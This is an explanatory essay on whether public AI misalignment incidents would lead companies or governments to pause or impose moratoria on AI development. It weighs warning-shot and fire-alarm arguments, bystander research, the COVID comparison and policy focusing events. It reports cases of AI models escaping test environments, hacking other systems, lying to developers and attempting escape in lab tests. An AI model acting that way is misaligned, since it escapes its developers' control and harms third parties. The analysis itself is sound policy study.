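# Would visible AI misalignment incidents lead to pauses or moratoria?

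## What counts as an incident, a pause and a moratorium

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, such as writing and running code, opening websites and sending messages. Developers train agents to do what people want, but the training does not always succeed. Suppose an agent does something serious that nobody asked for, and the public learns of it. What stops afterwards, for whom, and for how long? Some people expect that an early, public failure of this kind would frighten companies and governments into halting, or at least slowing, work on the most capable systems. Others doubt that any event could do this, or expect commercial and geopolitical rivalry to outweigh the fear.

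The dispute is hard to follow partly because people use its key terms in different ways. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had put off a stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Both uses of the word are defensible, since one company postponed one stage of its work while the rest of the industry carried on. By Amodei's account, the delay did not follow an incident, so it cannot show that incidents cause pauses.

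### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

A misalignment incident is an event in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, outside what they authorised it to do, without a human directing it to cause harm. The same damage can result from misuse, malfunction or misalignment. For example, traffic from an AI agent might overload a company's servers. If a criminal told the agent to attack them, this is misuse. If an engineer mistyped an address and sent the agent's test traffic there by mistake, it is an ordinary malfunction. If the agent was given a test to pass inside a sealed environment, but broke out and overloaded the servers while searching for something that would help it pass, it is a misalignment incident.

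Something like the last case happened in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MeriTalk also reports that Meta acknowledged one of its models hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave the model internet access. Because a person made the first mistake in the Meta case, people could dispute whether "misalignment" is the right word for it.

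Official definitions mostly classify incidents by harm, regardless of what the system was pursuing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. This definition does not distinguish misuse from misalignment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", in wording reproduced in techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*. The European Union's AI Act also excludes near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) from its "serious incidents".

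California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, comes closer to covering misalignment. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability yet reached. One clause covers loss of control of such a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company's servers and injures nobody would fall outside the first clause and could well fall outside the second.

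"Loss of control" requires more than misalignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes it as a model diverging so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the result. By that definition, an agent that its developer shuts down within the hour does not qualify, however alarming its behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a different definition that includes accidental cases, such as a society so dependent on AI that it can no longer agree to switch the AI off. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature and found no definition settled enough for policymakers to use.

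### Warning shots and fire alarms

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger of more capable systems while people can still contain the damage. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, records a stricter sense that covers only global catastrophes that lower the risk of human extinction by making people fear the next one. A LessWrong post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, calls a warning shot convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development after it. That is a reasonable target but a less useful definition, because a "convincing" warning shot would then convince policymakers by definition, and people disagree about whether incidents convince anyone.

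A fire alarm is a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act on a danger at once, regardless of how strong it is as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave the term this meaning in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had eight groups of three students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five groups did nothing about the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

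Everyone saw the same smoke, so the difference in how they responded came from whether other people were with them. In his fire alarm essay, Yudkowsky interprets this as people holding back for fear of looking foolish. He points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, but people get up for the alarm without embarrassment because they know everyone else has heard it too.

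An AI incident can therefore be a good warning shot but a poor fire alarm, if specialists change their minds after reading the technical report but each minister and chief executive waits for someone else to call for a halt first. Conversely, a vivid event could make it respectable to call for a halt even if it taught specialists nothing.

### From a repair to a worldwide halt

The mildest response to an incident is a repair, in which the developer closes the gap in its test environment, perhaps adds a monitor, and carries on. A stronger response is to withhold a release, though the company may still use the model internally, even to help build the next one. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the launch of the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after the new model did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite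 até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

A pause is a temporary stop that a developer chooses for itself. It may cover only some of the developer's work, because models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of data, and acquires its basic abilities. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A company can stop one stage and continue the other, and its choice affects how much the pause slows its progress. Working from figures that OpenAI published, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. A halt to pretraining alone might have slowed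 OpenAI rather little in those years. It would slow the company more now, since by the same figures pretraining has begun to improve again.

Anthropic's delay moved pretraining from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research inside the company continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses any model that "advances the frontier" in research on making later models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because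 the company had disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of capability work that does not stop it. To slow down together, developers need something to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches an agreed milestone (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (the unit of text it processes). Lower perplexity means better prediction.

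David Manheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens, which lowers their perplexity per token, so Anthropic would reach a naive limit on that measure sooner than OpenAI. Perplexity measured at pretraining also does not capture any gains a model makes afterwards. Exame observed that OpenAI had only made a proposal and had not announced an agreement between companies.

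A moratorium is a temporary stop that a public authority or binding agreement imposes on every developer it covers, unlike all of these, which developers choose. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed a national moratorium. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face dissolution. The bill's other main provision, a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, is a prohibition rather than a moratorium. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass.

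The most extreme measure is an international moratorium. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" halt to new large training runs. Governments have asked for much less. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, but neither measure would stop AI development by itself.

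### The chain from incident to moratorium

Eight things must happen for an incident to produce a moratorium that matters. The incident must occur, someone must detect it, and the developer or someone else must disclose it. People must then attribute it to misalignment and see it as a sign that later systems will do worse. Their concern must lead someone with the power to halt development to do so, and the halt must bind rivals and last.

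An incident can go unnoticed or be dismissed at any of these stages. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. An agent that hid what it was doing would presumably be harder to catch than an ordinary fault. Disclosure to an authority is also different from disclosure to the public. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a qualifying incident, but the report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Even a public incident is open to interpretation. A developer can describe it as a bug and point to the repair, and people may then conclude that the matter is closed.

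The later steps face political obstacles. A bill in the US Congress needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 there plus 290 in the House of Representatives to override a presidential veto. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November 2026 elections, so even a united party would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or override a veto.

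A national halt would still leave foreign rivals free to continue. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He concludes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that international coordination is likely necessary, because the American lead is much shorter than that.

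The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming all the earlier ones have held. The numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident happens | 95% | 95% |
| Someone detects it | 90% | 86% |
| The public learns of it | 85% | 73% |
| People attribute it to misalignment | 70% | 51% |
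| They take it to predict worse | 70% | 36% |
| Someone with the power to halt acts | 60% | 21% |
| The halt binds rivals | 50% | 11% |
| The halt lasts | 60% | 6% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of happening, but the chance that all eight happen is about one in sixteen. Even if each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all eight would be only 17%.

This kind of multiplication is easy to misuse, though, because the steps are not independent. Severity affects nearly all of them. An incident that kills hundreds of people is easier to detect, harder to conceal and more likely to make a legislature act than one that leaves odd entries in a server log. Suppose that four incidents in five are minor, and that each of the seven later steps holds 60% of the time after a minor incident and 95% of the time after a severe one. All seven steps then hold for 3% of minor incidents and 70% of severe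 ones, or 16% overall. Averaging the two kinds before multiplying would give 67% for each step and 6% for all seven.

Dependence can also work in the opposite direction. The more damning the evidence, the more a developer stands to lose by publishing it. A halt in one country also raises the reward for a rival elsewhere that continues.

There can also be more than one incident. On the table's figures, each incident that occurs has about a 7% chance of leading to a lasting moratorium. If ten incidents were independent, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one of them would lead to a lasting moratorium. But they would hardly be independent, because a president who vetoes the response to one incident will probably veto the response to the next, and the public may get used to incidents.

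A pause by a single company requires much less. Its staff have to notice what the agent did, judge that it was misaligned and worry about the next model, but nobody has to tell the public, win a vote or bind a competitor. If the table's figures for those steps also apply here, the chance of a pause is about 42%, seven times the chance of a lasting moratorium.

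## The argument that no event will create agreement

People can see the same accident and still disagree about what it means and what to do. Some writers on AI risk expect such disagreement after every AI incident, at least until it is too late to matter. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2017 essay on fire alarms. Nate Soares went further in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), using the COVID pandemic as evidence.

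Much of what they wrote supports the prediction that a response to an AI accident will come but will be late, weak or aimed at the wrong thing. Readers can easily come away thinking that no response will ever come. The difference matters because even a clumsy and badly reasoned response could stop a training run.

### The premises of the fire alarm essay

Yudkowsky's argument has three premises:

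1. People who see signs of a danger often hold back because they fear looking foolish, and they mistake this fear for doubt about the danger.
2. A fire alarm removes the fear by creating common knowledge, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.
3. No development in AI will do the same job before it is too late.

He concludes that anyone who waits for the alarm will wait too long, and should act on the evidence already available.

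He supports the first premise with a thought experiment. He asks the reader to imagine thinking there is a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) will arrive within some number of years, and feeling too unsure to act. He then adds that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on the right thing to do at those odds. If acting would now feel easy, the reader's hesitation had little to do with the odds.

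Most of the essay defends the third premise. Even inventors misjudge how close their own inventions are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, one group of researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group was asked a nearly equivalent question, when machines could take over every occupation, and their figure was 121 years.

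Milestones do not create agreement either, because people can explain each one away. When the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that a machine can win at chess without much general intelligence. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an AI safety explainer, AI systems have since passed the benchmarks people once proposed as alarms, but few observers concluded that AGI was imminent.

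The argument so far concerns signs that AGI is near. An accident raises the question of whether the systems people are already building are safe. Fermi's error about the future has little bearing on disputes about accidents, because people can see that a company's servers are down without forecasting anything, and investigators can often work out from logs whether an agent broke out of its test environment. The Deep Blue problem still applies, though. If engineers trace a break-in to a badly configured test, the incident shows something about AI and something about the test, and people can argue for years about how much it shows about each. They may agree on what happened and still disagree on what more capable systems would do.

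When an alarm rings in a building, people also know how to respond because they have practised leaving. Nobody has practised responding to an AI accident, and people who agree that one was serious may still want anything from a software fix to a worldwide halt. Grace (2021), in a reply to Yudkowsky, describes a similar problem with Hiroshima. The bombing was a natural moment for the world to take nuclear weapons seriously together, but it is unclear what the equivalent of evacuating would have been. If it was surrender, Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

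Yudkowsky ruled out an unmistakable sign that arrives in time and that everyone recognises, but he did not rule out panic. He wrote that any general panic about AI would come by coincidence, "based on terrible reasoning", and would focus on fairly trivial dangers. A legislature can pass a moratorium even for bad reasons, so his essay gives only limited support to the view that accidents cannot lead to one.

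### What the smoke experiment supports

Yudkowsky's first premise relies on Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment, in which 75% of students reported the smoke when alone, but only three of the eight groups of three did. The groups did even worse than those figures suggest, because any of the three students could have reported it. If all three had behaved as students did when alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Within four minutes, three-quarters of the lone students had reported the smoke, compared with only one of the eight groups.

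Yudkowsky attributes this to embarrassment, but the students gave a different explanation. Those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. Grace points out that Latané and Darley themselves thought being with calm people had changed how the students interpreted the smoke.

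The two explanations differ on what an AI accident would have to do. If officials are frightened but hiding it, the accident only has to make fear respectable for them to express it. If their colleagues' calm has persuaded them that nothing is wrong, the accident also has to change their minds.

Grace finds another difficulty in an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, in which participants heard what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. They were much less likely to help if they believed that four other people could hear it too. Embarrassment is a poor explanation for that, because none of the others could see how a participant responded. She also observes that the smoke in the later experiment was harmless, so the groups that ignored it were right.

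In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues narrowed the finding by pooling the results of earlier bystander studies. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, their meta-analysis showed that the presence of others does not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and can even encourage them. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* appears to describe the same analysis more cautiously, saying that the presence of others still discourages people from helping, but less so when the situation seems dangerous, a perpetrator is present or the helper risks physical harm.

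Richard Philpot and colleagues studied CCTV footage of real conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. The review *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reports that bystanders intervened in just over 90% of them. That figure counts every conflict in which at least one bystander stepped in. If 20 people watch a fight and each has an independent 11% chance of intervening, somebody intervenes 90% of the time, even though most of the crowd does nothing. Although a few bystanders may be enough to break up a fight, one worried minister cannot impose a moratorium.

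The newer work weakens the analogy for some accidents. People in a street can usually recognize a fight, whereas the students could not tell smoke from steam. An accident in which an AI system plainly killed people would be more like the fight. A few odd entries in a server log would be more like the smoke, and Yudkowsky expects every sign to be open to dispute in the same way. However, none of these studies tested the people whose decisions would count. The researchers observed members of the public for a few minutes, while a head of government has weeks to think, a staff of advisers and a party to keep happy.

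### How groups act without an alarm

Grace tentatively accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching, but she disputes that alarms are usually what prompts them to act, even in fires. In an unpublished rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm rang. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Grace quotes an evacuation expert who said that diners who had paid for their food could see the smoke and hear the alarms, but thought they had time to finish eating. In another filmed experiment, people who had sat through an alarm left promptly when someone in a vest told them to go.

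In Grace's account, groups become alarmed gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second person thinks they can, and a third gets up to look. Each step makes the next less embarrassing, because the people who spoke first have already risked looking silly. A group can also fail to become alarmed. Grace describes hearing a very loud bang while standing in a foreign square with colleagues. They joked about bombs, nobody answered a joke with a serious remark, and the conversation moved on.

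She gives examples of societies becoming cautious in this gradual way. A few scientists worried that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, others investigated, and in 1976 a report from the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the idea. National bans followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from different organisms, also began with a few researchers. It grew until scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, although some colleagues opposed the precautions to the end.

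If Grace is right, an AI accident may need to convince only a few people at first, who would make it easier for others to speak up after the next one. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 seems to have worked a little like this. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* records that it raised public awareness and that attention to AI safety then increased significantly. By late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist had both publicly proposed ways to slow the field, so voicing the concern can hardly still be embarrassing. This counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that people would feel much the same nervous uncertainty until very near the end. But Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, even though he has voiced the concern publicly, so embarrassment cannot be the only obstacle.

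One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, thinks it supports Yudkowsky's point. If most dangers come without a natural alarm, the commenter argues, nobody has set up a way to create common knowledge about them, which was Yudkowsky's worry. Grace's answer is that people build fire alarms. Somebody chose how much smoke should set one off, and an official wrote the rule that students must leave the dormitory when it rings. The official wrote the rule from a distance and long before any fire, and so had no reason to feel embarrassed. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing a measurable threshold in advance, agreeing on the precautions that will follow, and giving someone the authority to insist on them.

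Grace's reply is a good answer to the claim that people cannot act without an alarm, but a weaker one to the worry that they will act too late. She writes in a footnote that she suspects the coordinated moment to act on AI will come too late. The ozone and DNA cases took years, and AI developers release new models every few months, so the same process would have to run much faster to catch up.

### The COVID comparison

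Soares thinks the world has already had a trial run for reaching agreement on AI. In early 2021 he advised people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom work on reducing the risk of global catastrophes, to do everything they could to improve governments' handling of biological risks. He saw this as practice for AI. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus deadlier or more contagious to study it. He argued that if governments would not agree to ban that research after a pandemic that had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, they would not agree on AI.

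Soares means the comparison to be generous to governments, since the biological research should be easier to restrict than AI. The public often pays for the research, few scientists do it, and in his view the only force behind it is "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it’s cool and might be helpful". AI has far more money behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe from it is more abstract. Yet by 2022, he wrote, the effort to change policy on the biological research had achieved "approximately nothing".

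Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the comparison in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They take no position on whether COVID escaped from a laboratory. They argue that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to ban the most dangerous experiments, because so little would be lost by banning them. They wrote that, as of August 2025, gain-of-function research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and that political polarisation might have made the problem harder to solve than before the pandemic.

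COVID did provoke an enormous response. Governments closed schools and businesses within weeks and quickly paid for vaccines. They addressed the immediate harm but did much less about research that might cause the next pandemic. The equivalent for AI would be to shut down the offending agent, repair the damage and let training continue. Soares has found good evidence for this pattern of responding badly.

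"Approximately nothing" now looks too strong even for laboratory research. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a note that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function work, though they saw little or no global coordination. Replies to Soares's post are mixed on pandemic preparedness more broadly. Congress dropped $30 billion for preparedness from a large spending bill, but one commenter pointed to smaller sums that might still get through. Another, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, thought that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying.

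The dispute over where COVID came from also limits the comparison. Governments that could not establish whether a laboratory was to blame had an excuse not to restrict laboratories. An AI developer may have a record of everything its agent did, and may publish it. It would then be easier to establish whether AI caused the damage than it was to establish where the virus came from, although people could still argue over whether the cause was misalignment or a human mistake.

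The lack of a ban after COVID is also only one case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially saw a 30% chance that governments generally respond well to warning shots. Suppose also that governments that do would have banned the riskiest research after COVID 60% of the time, and other governments 10% of the time. The absence of a ban should then lower the 30% to 16%, a substantial drop but well short of zero. One commenter, who thought that a government could manage a hard problem while mishandling an easier one, suggested still giving sensible government action on AI perhaps a 10% chance.

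Another commenter listed cases in which the United States had acted forcefully, sometimes before any harm occurred. It responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, fixed the Y2K computer bug, helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and set up a system to track asteroids. The commenter thought governments do better when the harm is sudden, when it could affect decision-makers personally, and when workable options already exist. An AI accident might meet those conditions better than COVID did.

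Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that all those problems were easier than AI. He thought relying on governments would make sense only if there were clear signs that outsiders could help one perform better than any government has before. This position is coherent, but it gives up the claim that governments ignore warnings. Bensinger argues instead that their best past responses would not be good enough for AI. Whether he is right depends on how hard the AI problem is, and COVID provides no evidence on that.

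Soares has some sympathy for the idea that advisers who were too junior to have influence in 2021 will have more in twenty years. A commenter with experience of institutional reform added that campaigners normally expect a major law to take six to ten years. If so, the lack of results by 2022 was weak evidence of permanent failure, but a campaign that starts after an AI accident may well finish too late. Another reader thought that a warning shot could persuade the leading companies to slow down without any change in policy, which might gain a couple of years. Soares's evidence is about governments, so it does not rule that out.

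### Accidents that point to the wrong danger

*Will there be warning shots?* also contains an argument that does not depend on COVID. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to stop it, so any survivable disaster will come from a much weaker system. People may then draw the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. The AI companies might reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better defence against pandemics. If the terrorist had deceived the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

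The example involves misuse, so it is easy to blame the person. It would be harder to shift attention from the system if an agent had attacked someone on its own initiative. In the discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one contributor argues that catching a highly capable model clearly trying to subvert its security would be an adequate warning, because it would show both ability and misalignment. The contributor does not claim that anyone is likely to catch one.

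Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even this would be enough. AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory settings, and by 2025 the world had responded with "a collective shrug". They accept that the tests were contrived and that the models misbehaved only some of the time. But they fear that people will get used to such attempts and no longer treat slightly more determined or competent ones as news, until one succeeds. In Grace's account, by contrast, each sign makes the next easier to take seriously. Both could happen at once, with specialists growing more worried while everyone else loses interest.

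They also think AI developers are badly placed to learn from accidents. After a cabin fire killed the three crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers cannot examine a model in that way, so they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This is a reason to expect poor repairs, though it could also become a reason to halt development if officials realised that nobody could explain the fault or promise that it was gone.

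The two authors do not rule out a ban after an accident, and they answer the question in their title with "maybe". They point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians already worried about superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for pausing AI, similarly writes in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that ChatGPT was a warning shot for her because she had spent years working out what such a system would imply. She thinks several other warning shots were wasted because even the experts could not agree at the time on what was happening.

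Political scientists who study focusing events also stress the value of having a proposal ready. Campaigners for a moratorium can prepare one, but so can AI companies. If the companies in the bioweapon example give the minister a plan for faster defensive AI the next morning, and nobody has a workable plan for a halt, the disaster may well speed up development.

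## The argument that an early failure would slow development

Before any accident, a politician who wants to halt AI development has to ask companies to give up profits to prevent a harm that nobody has suffered, and experts disagree about whether anyone will. If an AI agent then shut down a hospital network and several patients died, the politician could name the patients, the company and the model. Reporters would ask what the company knew, and the families would sue. Legislators who had ignored an AI bill because their voters never mentioned the subject would start getting letters about it, and the same bill might then win a majority.

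This hopeful argument does not depend on everyone agreeing about how dangerous later systems will be. Voters can support a halt because they are angry with a company, and a senator can support it because the voters do. Decades of political science research on how disasters lead to laws also provide some evidence for the argument.

### From a disaster to a law

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach a government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory, which divides policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for the attention of officials, who hear about them through statistics, feedback on existing programmes, and disasters. In the policy stream, experts develop and compare proposals. The strongest proposals are technically viable and easy to implement,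 according to *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), by the think tank Brookings. The politics stream includes election results, pressure from interest groups and the public mood. When the three streams come together, a policy window opens, and supporters of a change have a chance to pass it.

In the hospital example, the deaths would draw officials' attention to AI and probably change the public mood, but they would not produce a bill or change who sits in the Senate. If a workable proposal for a moratorium already existed, its supporters could argue that it would have saved the patients. They would have to hurry, because DeLeo and colleagues say that policy windows last only while the public and the media are focused on the disaster and recovery. Without such a proposal, officials would choose from whatever was ready, perhaps a rule about testing hospital software.

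In 1997 the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea so that researchers could measure it. He defined a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland added the word "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

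The hospital deaths would fit this definition if people quickly learned what had caused them. A near miss could fit it too. A break-in by an agent would fit less well if the developer first reported it to a state office and told the public weeks later, because the company and the officials would have had time to agree on an explanation. A gradual rise in misbehaviour by office software would not fit.

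DeLeo and colleagues did not consider COVID a classic focusing event, partly because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, although they found that it had a profound effect on what Congress and the press discussed. Soares's COVID comparison may therefore be a poor guide to how governments would respond to a sudden AI accident.

### What Birkland's research found

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. It found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, and these groups often tried to widen the issue or contain it.

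Those findings concern what officials discuss, and passing a law is much harder. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters do not produce the mobilisation people expect. They cite research by O'Donovan (2017) suggesting that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which open instead as a government gains experience of a problem, and sometimes as its neighbours do. None of these findings gives the percentage of disasters that lead to new laws. A count of laws could mislead anyway, because legislatures often respond to a disaster by giving more money to existing programmes without asking whether they work.

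The hopeful case has one very good precedent. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. According to Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act became law the following year.

Congress acted quickly after the spill, but it had been debating the subject for fourteen years. The campaign for an AI moratorium is much younger, and the bill from Sanders and Casar dates only from September 2026. The Oil Pollution Act also changed how companies prevented and responded to spills but let the industry keep operating. A similar AI law might require stronger test environments while letting training continue. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that focusing events work differently in different policy fields, so oil is an uncertain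 guide to AI.

Organised advocates can work against a law as well as for it. DeLeo and colleagues write that on bitterly contested issues, rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem, and attention rises without any change in policy. The same could easily happen with AI companies and campaigners for a moratorium.

Blame may also be less useful than the hopeful case assumes. DeLeo and colleagues say events have more influence when people can claim nobody foresaw them, because the officials responsible can then attribute the harm to chance. Officials could not easily claim that nobody foresaw an AI accident after years of public warnings from developers. The public would find it easier to blame the officials, who would therefore have more reason to play the accident down.

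### Survival by way of accidents

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) extend the hopeful case to the survival of humanity. They start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems did appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy people (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

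Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. The first is that there is no global agreement that AI threatens humanity. They quote a 2024 interview in which Amodei said there was no emergency yet, just "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". The second is that AI is very tempting to develop and becomes harder to give up as people build it into their work and daily lives. The third is that developers are in a race. The winner could gain enormously while everyone shares the risk, and if one developer drops out, its rivals will go on creating that risk.

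Enough accidents might reduce the disagreement by convincing people that AI is too dangerous to develop. An accident could also ease the race by creating a Schelling point, an option that stands out so clearly that rivals can converge on it without much negotiation. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that governments might settle on banning the specific capability that produced the accident. They do not claim that accidents would remove the temptation to develop AI, which would be just as profitable as before. A Schelling point would also only help rivals agree on what to ban, and each would still have to believe that the others were complying.

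Larger accidents are more likely to produce a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small accident has a 90% chance of happening and a 1% chance of leading to a ban if it does. For a serious accident, the chances are 30% and 20%, and for an enormous one, 2% and 80%. Multiplying each pair gives a 0.9% chance of a ban through a small accident, 6% through a serious one and 1.6% through an enormous one. On these numbers, most of the chance of a ban comes from medium-sized accidents.

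According to Cappelen and colleagues, even a large accident would slow development only if the AI system clearly caused it and developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Meeting the first condition can make the second harder to meet, because the logs investigators use to prove that an agent did the damage may also help engineers prevent a repeat. Both could still hold if investigators could establish exactly what the agent did but nobody could explain why, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

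Cappelen and colleagues cite as precedents the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents, which made reactors harder to build. They acknowledge that car crashes kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet governments have not banned cars or polluting devices in general. They also note that none of their precedents has held back a technology for anything close to the thousand years or so they have in mind. A ten-year moratorium would fall far short of their standard, but it could still give researchers time to make AI safer.

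### Whether preventing accidents removes the warnings

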